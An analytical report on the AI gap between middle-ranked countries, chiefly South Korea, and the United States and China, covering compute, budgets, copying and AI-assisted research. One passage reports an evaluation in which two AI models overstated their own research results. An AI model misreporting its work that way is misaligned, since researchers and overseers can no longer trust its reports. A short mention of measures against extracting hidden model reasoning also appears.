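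A weaker state that pulled ahead would be in a worse position than either superpower. Deterrence is mutual only if each side can hurt the other. An attack on a country with two large data centres could destroy its whole project in one night, and it could not do the same damage to a rival with dozens. A larger country would also have reason to steal its methods, which it could run on far more chips.

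The danger to a challenger would depend on whose ally it was. China would have to consider the American response before attacking a data centre in South Korea. The United States would have little need to attack an ally, because it could withhold chips, or its companies could hire the researchers or buy the laboratory. Secrecy would protect a weaker state for a while, especially if its advantage lay in algorithms. After that, it would probably have to give up its sole lead by sharing its system with a stronger country in return for protection.

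## How far behind in AI are the middle-ranked countries?

No middle-ranked country has come close enough to the lead in AI to give a rival good reason to sabotage it. These countries are very far behind the United States in chips, money and researchers. South Korea's best models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chips, but the other middle-ranked countries are behind South Korea.

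### Who has the computing power?

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but warns that memory and software also affect how much a chip can do in practice.

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, China had 15 percent, and everyone else had 10 percent. Its newest estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and dates from October 2026. Of all the AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72 percent went to the United States, about 10 percent to China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent to everyone else. The two estimates use different methods, so the rise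 from 10 to 18 percent doesn't show that the other countries are catching up. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on the same data.

China's share of AI computing power depends a good deal on how it is measured. It has about 18 percent of the chips, but many of them are slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents and 11.5 percent by electrical power, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

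Figures for middle-ranked countries are scarcer. Europe 2031 puts the whole of Europe at about 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025, and projects only slightly more than 5 percent in 2031 if policy doesn't change. A Hindi-language article from ABP Live gives India 1.6 percent, without explaining where the number comes from.

#### Location, ownership and use

A country that hosts chips doesn't necessarily own them or get to use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of their chips are in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent most of what they use.

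The Emirati company G42 is building a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, and American companies will help run it. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. That section is therefore Emirati if computing capacity is counted by location, but American if it is counted by user.

The 18 percent outside the United States and China overstates what middle-ranked countries could use to build their own models. A host government can tax a data centre and control its electricity supply, and could seize the building in an emergency. But the owner normally chooses the customers, and American export rules still apply to the chips. A national laboratory needs to know how many chips it can use for months at a time and who could take them away.

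### Money, researchers and suppliers

The gap in private AI investment is even wider. The Indian Express' *India has 50K-strong AI talent pool but leads world in net outflows* (2026) reports Stanford's figures for 2025.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | $285 billion |
| China | $12.4 billion |
| Britain | $5.9 billion |
| France | $4.4 billion |
| Canada | $4.3 billion |
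| India | $4.1 billion |

American companies attracted about 65 times as much private investment as French ones. The table understates China's effort, because Chinese state funds also invest heavily. Private investment is also a poor predictor of model quality, since China had only about twice as much as Britain but has far better models.

AI researchers are less concentrated in the United States and China than AI investment is. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* describes a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, who tracked people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three-quarters of the 2025 group work in the United States or China, with China six percentage points ahead. The other quarter work elsewhere, a much larger share than middle-ranked countries have of the investment. But having a paper at NeurIPS doesn't show that a researcher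 can run a huge training project, and the few people who have run one mostly work for the leading laboratories.

Nearly all the countries that build their own models use American chips. The research firm Counterpoint examined more than 170 models from 55 countries other than the United States and China, and found that 92.4 percent used Nvidia chips for training or for serving users (박, 2026, *세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*). Korea is a partial exception because the Korean start-up Motif Technologies builds its models on chips from AMD. But AMD is also American, so this protects Korea from Nvidia's prices more than from decisions by the US government.

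### South Korea's national model project

South Korea has made the most determined attempt to catch up of any middle-ranked country. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build Korean AI models with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. It lends chips to the competing teams and eliminates some of them at each review. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the country was severely short of AI chips at the time and that few Korean companies were trying to build their own models.

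Stanford's AI Index, which draws on Epoch AI's list of notable models, credited Korea with one model for 2024 and eight for 2025, while France's count fell from three to one. Five of the eight came from the national project, according to 안's *AI 사용 증가율 1위 대한민국, 그런데 왜 공공 데이터는 아직 문서 지옥일까*. Other reports of the index give Korea five models in total but still rank it third, behind the United States and China.

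#### The August 2026 review

The best Korean model was 19 points behind the world's leading model on the Artificial Analysis index at the first review, in January 2026, and 16 points behind at the second, in August. OhmyNews reports that the best Korean model scored 47, which implies 63 for the leader. Korea ranked third by country, and its best model ranked sixth in the world among open-weight models. Only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40.

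The Korean models did better in some areas than they did overall. SK Telecom's A.X K2 reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Upstage's Solar Open 2 could take in a document of several hundred pages at once, as the top American models can. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 came ninth in the world on a test of how well models avoid making things up.

The project was still a long way from its target. A score of 47 is about 75 percent of 63, and 95 percent would be about 60. (An index score isn't really a percentage of performance, but the government never gave a more exact definition.) The review also eliminated Motif, although OhmyNews describes its Motif 3 as the best-performing model from any country except the United States and China. Test scores counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while experts awarded 35 and ordinary users 25. Those 60 points were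 partly for how useful a model would be to industry and the public, which is a sensible thing to want from a national model but is different from getting closer to the frontier.

#### After Mythos

The August index showed Korea's gap narrowing from 19 points to 16, but Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said in October that the gap had widened. He said progress had sped up since April, when Anthropic showed its Mythos model to selected users. Both could be true. Mythos alarmed governments mainly because of its skill at hacking, which a general index may capture poorly. A 16-point gap can also take more work to close than a 19-point one if the later points are harder to gain.

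In May and June the ministry asked about ten experts from major AI companies whether to continue as before. They reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale, with its resources concentrated in one place. Critics thought the government should have seen this sooner. Ryu replied, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" His defence is fair, but it also shows the risk of setting a target as a percentage of a frontier that keeps moving.

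### The frontier programme

In October the government announced a frontier programme separate from the competition. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) gives its budget as 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion is for training data. The government will buy shares in the project, possibly through a special company, and private partners must match the government's money.

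Officials differ about what the programme should aim for. President Lee Jae Myung told parliament on 2 November that the aim was world-leading performance, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). At a press briefing on 2 October, Ryu had called it unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and thought Korea could aim for a model close to China's best, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. If Ryu's goal is the real one, even the most ambitious programme in a middle-ranked country is not trying to take the lead.

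The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) lists 9.4 trillion won for AI at the science ministry, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and training people. It gives no separate figure for the frontier programme, so that programme's 4.7 trillion may have changed slightly. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose recipients around February 2027. Work should start in March.

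#### How much computing power is that?

Nvidia lists the Rubin processor's top training speed as about 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, against about 2 quadrillion for the H100. At that speed, one Rubin matches about 8.8 H100s, and 10,000 match about 88,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading laboratories were using in December 2025.

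| User | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 35% |
| Korean frontier programme (planned for 2027) | 88,000 | 5% |
| One finalist in the Korean competition (1,000 B200 chips) | 2,300 | 0.1% |

The programme would have about 40 times as much computing power as one finalist in the competition, but only about a twentieth of what OpenAI had more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's figures for the laboratories are uncertain, and OpenAI's could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

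The number of Korean chips is uncertain. At 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 chips, each would cost about $290,000, far more than one processor should. The money presumably also pays for servers, networking and a building, or the government may be counting boards that carry two processors each. If it is counting boards, the total would be about 176,000 H100-equivalents, or a tenth of OpenAI's.

By the time the Korean chips are running, the American laboratories will have many more. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast another fourfold rise in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, or 80 times the Korean total. If private partners bought as many chips as the government, the ratio would still be about 40 to 1. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion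 on computing power in 2026, some 14 times the cost of the whole Korean programme.

#### Is it enough to train a frontier model?

The Korean chips could still train a very large model. At 30 percent of their top speed, 10,000 Rubins could do 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about three weeks. They could do the estimated 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4 in less than four months.

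Korea would have much less computing power for everything besides that final run. Epoch AI has found that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments show which training methods work, and a team that can run only a few has to guess more often. But OpenAI used roughly half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, which a Korean laboratory with few customers wouldn't need to do at first. If the laboratory used all its computing power for research and training, it would have about a tenth of what OpenAI had for them in 2025.

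Ryu's aim of approaching China's best models therefore looks much more realistic than overtaking OpenAI. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that its companies use remotely. Many laboratories and other businesses share that total, so one Korean project with the equivalent of 88,000 H100s would have a respectable amount.

Some Korean experts doubt the plan for other reasons. In the Korea Times article *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University asks why anyone would use the competition's winning models if the frontier programme produced a better one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the competition was also meant to produce a frontier model when it began, and that the frontier will be different again next year. He suggests improving existing Korean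 models instead of starting from scratch. That would probably be faster, but it would tie the new project to designs that teams made with very little computing power.

### France, the Emirates and Canada

France, the United Arab Emirates and Canada entered the race before Korea's national project began, and a few years ago they were better placed than Korea. All four Korean models in the August review scored 31 or more and beat the main European and Canadian models, so those probably scored about 31 at most. The Emirati models scored no more than 40, since only three other countries had scored above that.

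#### Mistral

Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. Its Mixtral model, released that December, was about as good as the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and anyone could download it. Mistral has since raised much more money than most European start-ups, including €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. These have about as much computing power as 35,000 H100s, or 2 percent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

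France may get a much larger site. Epoch AI lists a planned 1-gigawatt campus with French and Emirati investment and Mistral as a user. It could hold 500,000 chips by 2028, equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s, which is slightly more than Anthropic was using in December 2025. But Mistral would share the campus with other customers, and the leading laboratories will have grown a lot by then.

#### Falcon and K2

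The Emirates have two main families of models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes Falcon. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 or SK Telecom's A.X K2. The state funds both institutions, and neither has published a full budget.

The gap in training compute was much smaller in September 2023, when the Emirates released Falcon 180B. The model had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That was nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, then the best model in the world. The Emirates have since focused more on smaller models and on hosting American data centres. The first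 K2 Think, released in September 2025, had only 32 billion parameters and was built on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The university later trained a larger K2 model from scratch.

#### Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, has the strongest scientific background of these companies. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Cohere raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. The Canadian government had earlier promised it up to C$240 million for computing power. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments that want to run a model on their own machines. These customers care about security and cost as much as benchmark scores, so Cohere can do well without being near the frontier.

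#### Brief leads

Models from all three countries have topped a ranking of open models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, ranked them by test scores. Chatbot Arena ranked them by the votes of users who compared two answers without knowing which model had written each.

| Model | Ranking of open models | Took first place | Overtaken by | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B (Emirates) | Hugging Face | May 2023 | Llama 2 (United States) | Under 2 months |
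| Falcon 180B (Emirates) | Hugging Face, before fine-tuning | September 2023 | Yi-34B (China) | About 2 months |
| Mixtral 8x7B (France) | Chatbot Arena | December 2023 | Qwen 1.5 (China) | About 2 months |
| Command R+ (Canada, by Cohere) | Chatbot Arena | April 2024 | Llama 3 (United States) | About 10 days |

Closed American models were ahead of all these models throughout. An American or Chinese company overtook each one within about two months. Yi-34B overtook Falcon 180B with less than a fifth as many parameters, so Falcon's larger size did not keep it ahead. The middle-ranked countries could lead in open models while few large companies were publishing theirs. Once Meta and Alibaba invested heavily in open models, they could release better ones faster.

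### How many months behind?

A gap in points on the Artificial Analysis index doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. A follower 16 points behind is four months behind if the leading model gains 4 points a month, but sixteen months behind if it gains 1. Scores also tend to bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so the gap in points can shrink even if the follower isn't catching up. New tests also change the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November, after the index had switched to harder tests, so the Korean model that scored 47 in August was not as good.

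The leaders' rate of progress gives a rough way to convert Korea's gap from points into months. In the January review, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with a score of 51, and LG's K-EXAONE scored 32. By August the top score was 63, a gain of 12 points in seven months, or about 1.7 a month. At that rate, Korea's 16-point gap is equivalent to a little over nine months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 48 on the January scale, close to Korea's August score, which also puts Korea about nine months behind. Both estimates assume that the tests changed little between the two reviews.

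A European or Canadian model with 31 points in August would have been 32 points behind, or about a year and a half at the same rate. The time estimate is less reliable because it assumes the leaders were advancing at the same speed long before January.

Most published estimates in months cover China or open-weight models in general. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag by an average of four months. Korea's lag is probably at least that long, since five other open-weight models scored higher than its best one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China is about 6.5 months behind. The institute calculated that America's advantage in training compute, roughly 16 to 1, would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference between the two figures mainly to distillation.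 On this estimate, Korea would still be about half a year behind the United States if it caught up with China.

The institute's calculation implies about 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the compute advantage, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. In the first half of 2026 the Korean government lent each team about 768 B200 chips, or roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power. A thousandfold disadvantage is ten doublings, which would put Korea about 32 months behind instead of nine. The comparison is crude, because some Korean companies also have their own chips and OpenAI doesn't put all its computing power into one model. But a few thousand extra chips would shorten the predicted lag by only a few months, so most of the difference between 32 months and nine must come from something other than computing power.

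## Can ideas and copying replace computing power?

South Korea's models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chips alone. Better training methods and copying probably explain most of the difference. Both can help a country with few chips get closer to the leader, but it also needs its own ideas to take the lead.

### The same performance for less

Developers keep finding ways to train models with fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 4.6 months, so a level that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

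A finalist in South Korea's national competition had about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Running at 30 percent of their top speed, those chips would need 2.3 years to do 10^26 operations. With methods a year more advanced, they could reach the same performance in less than five months, and with methods two years more advanced, in just over three weeks.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. The business professor Ethan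 Mollick said the company told him early in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a remark that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. The $3.5 billion budget of Korea's frontier programme would pay for 100 such runs at $35 million each.

The largest models may be exceptions. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* notes that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The 10,000 chips that Korea plans to buy could perform that many in about seven months.

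Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, it practises tasks, and the training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan compared how well models predicted text after the first stage with their final scores on a broad capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at it but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but a bigger first stage would not have produced these gains.

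Money doesn't guarantee good methods either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that could spend billions of dollars on a leading model and judged that three were getting little for it. One was Meta, which had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model.

All this makes it cheaper to enter the race, but the leader can use the same methods on more chips. Suppose that methods become six times as efficient each year and that everyone's training compute grows about fourfold, as it has for notable models. Together, these gains are equivalent to about 25 times as much compute each year. A follower that knew every method but had a twentieth of the leader's compute would be about 11 months behind. To catch up, it would need methods 20 times as efficient as the leader's, which is about 20 months of progress at the sixfold rate. So far,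 the companies with better methods also seem to be the ones with the chips. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'.

### Gains that depend on scale

A small developer may not get the full benefit of the methods it knows. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Together, the changes they tested accounted for only a 7.9-fold gain. After adding improvements from other research, they could still explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

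Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers made training 352 times more efficient. They attributed another 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Together, these two changes gave a gain of about 1,300-fold, and the other changes they could account for contributed a further factor of about 2.6, bringing the total to 3,360-fold.

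In 2020 Kaplan and other researchers recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a better balance between the two in 2022. The earlier estimates were wrong partly because the experiments behind them were too small. A country that can afford only small experiments is more likely to make this kind of mistake.

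The results for large models are uncertain, because the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The period they studied also ended before reinforcement learning became so important. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found hardly any gains of this type in published results.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. This is a bigger problem for universities and start-ups than for a country with one large cluster. Korea's planned chips could handle a training run of 10^26 operations, larger than any in 2023, so Korea would get the gains that appear at that scale.

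*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which performance equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If both are 10, performance is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until there is more compute. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were all building bigger models. A country short of chips has a good reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, which the richest laboratories may have neglected, though nobody knows whether many remain to be found.

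Searching for new ideas takes chips, since experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The economist Li Gan assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. By that rule, a laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's research compute would work at 22 percent of the leader's speed. The gap in speed is smaller than the gap in compute, but to overtake through ideas alone, the laboratory would have to find them faster than the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect this of laboratories with few chips.

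### DeepSeek in 2025

The best-known case of ideas making up for a lack of chips is that of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 scored 79.2. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only six weeks earlier. A week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, largely because investors thought AI might need fewer chips.

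The widely reported figure of less than $6 million for R1 came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which the company priced at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. That total excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Another developer that already knew how to train V3 would pay roughly $5.6 million to repeat the final run, but a laboratory that can work out how to do it costs closer to $1.6 billion.

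V3 was efficient, but not far ahead of the trend. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and was weaker. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold a year, matching GPT-4 after 21 months would take 23 times less compute.

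DeepSeek did not go on to take the lead. Its V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the frontier in 2026, close to Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that average, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How methods reach followers

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. The laboratories benefit from following in several ways, most of which are also open to a middle-ranked country.

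Published papers are the oldest way for ideas to spread. Anyone could read the transformer paper in 2017, but the leading companies now publish much less about their methods. When METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish explained that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

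People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Hynix learned Samsung's production methods from a Samsung engineer. A few people with experience of very large training runs could save a national laboratory many failed experiments.

Open weights let a follower start from a finished model, as the Emirati team behind the first K2 Think did with Alibaba's Qwen. The weights come without the training data or a full account of how the developer made the model. Still, a follower that builds on the best open-weight model starts only about four months behind the best closed models.

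Waiting also makes training cheaper. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for the simulated tasks they use in reinforcement learning. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later, for much less.

DeepSeek tested distillation by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME problems. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47 percent. Copying R1 was much more effective than reinforcement learning for a model of that size, although the copy still scored below R1's 79.8 percent.

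American companies are trying to stop others from copying their models this way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting it. ChinaTalk reports an early estimate by Anthropic that these measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. The measures work less well for programming, where a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

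A government-backed laboratory in an allied country would find it hard to do the same, because American companies' terms forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. It could distil Chinese open-weight models instead, since their licences are usually more permissive, but those models are months behind the American ones.

### Why copying stops short of the lead

Copying saves effort because someone else has already made the discoveries, but there is less left to copy as the copier catches up. For example, a model that learns from a stronger model's solutions gets no examples of problems the stronger model can't solve.

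A follower can still use copying as a starting point. It could distil a good programming model cheaply, then spend its own budget on further reinforcement learning, using tests to check whether the code works. The result could outperform the original model in a narrow field. Samsung did something similar in memory chips, first learning from others and then investing more than they did. A country with a small fraction of the leader's compute would have to rely on better ideas to move ahead after copying.

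A country that used better ideas to make up for having less computing power would also have to keep those ideas to itself for a while. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American laboratories could use them on far more chips. According to ChinaTalk, China has produced important innovations, especially in efficiency, but American ones far outnumber them, and ideas spread in both directions.

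### Does a bigger budget buy a lasting edge?

The answer depends partly on what people want the models to do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if a gap remains.

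Any measure with an upper limit is meek, while a measure without one is usually mighty. A test score can't exceed 100 percent, so the leader gets close to that limit and the follower slowly does too. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible without a serious mistake. The first will eventually see little difference between the leader's and the follower's models, while the second will always prefer the leader's.

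Both engineers could be using the same models. Suppose two developers start with models that get 16 percent of steps wrong. The leader halves its error rate every year, and the follower halves its own every two years.

| Year | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap in success rate | Steps per error, leader | Steps per error, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 0 points | 6 | 6 |
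| 2 | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 100 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2% | 1.75 points | 400 | 50 |
| 8 | 0.06% | 1% | 0.94 points | 1,600 | 100 |

The gap in success rate almost disappears, but by year 8 the leader's model can take 16 times as many steps before it makes a mistake. Real progress would probably be slower, because Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

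Some measures without an upper limit are also meek, but only if they grow extremely slowly. The dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the follower's compute grows tenfold in each period and the leader's a hundredfold, the logarithm of the leader's compute grows twice as fast as the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant gap. Most unbounded measures in use grow faster than this. Ho and colleagues found that a general scale of AI capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the gap on that scale widens for as long as the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's.

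Reading invoices is a limited task that a cheap model will eventually do almost perfectly. Scientific research and cyberattacks may be different, because they can involve many connected steps, and an attacker has to outdo a defender who is also improving. A middle-ranked country's own models could therefore be good enough for much of its economy while it still depended on foreign models for the hardest work.

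These results describe the very long run and don't predict when a gap will close. On a mighty measure, the leader keeps its advantage permanently only if its spending keeps growing faster than everyone else's. A country that wants to be first gains little from a meek measure, because a follower can at best tie with the leader.

### AI that does AI research

The leader's advantage could also compound if its models help it build the next ones. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

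That estimate is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

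Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI, instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Some employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about that.

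In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic's models also write most of that company's code, so the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much research has sped up. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

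In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could make a research discovery without help. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

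These findings are compatible, because models that can't yet make an important discovery can still write code, run experiments and find faults, which leaves researchers more time for ideas. A laboratory with good researchers and plenty of chips would gain the most from this help.

A follower can also gain from this speed-up if it can rent the same models. But the leader uses its newest models before it sells them, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreign customers. Running thousands of AI assistants and their experiments also takes chips. Followers will therefore probably get the speed-up late, and get less of it.

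Measuring a lead in months can make a follower seem to be keeping up when it is falling further behind. Suppose that a follower is nine months behind, roughly Korea's position in August 2026, and that the leader doubles its speed while the follower doesn't. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower has made 12, so the gap has grown from 9 months of old-rate progress to 21. But the leader passed the follower's new level only 10.5 months earlier, so the lag in calendar time has grown by just 1.5 months.

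### A leader and a follower in one model

Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* combines copying, computing power and automated research. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast. At full speed the leader needs 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the progress and 3 on the second.

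The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The follower's own research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability, so copying provides 81 percent of its progress at first.

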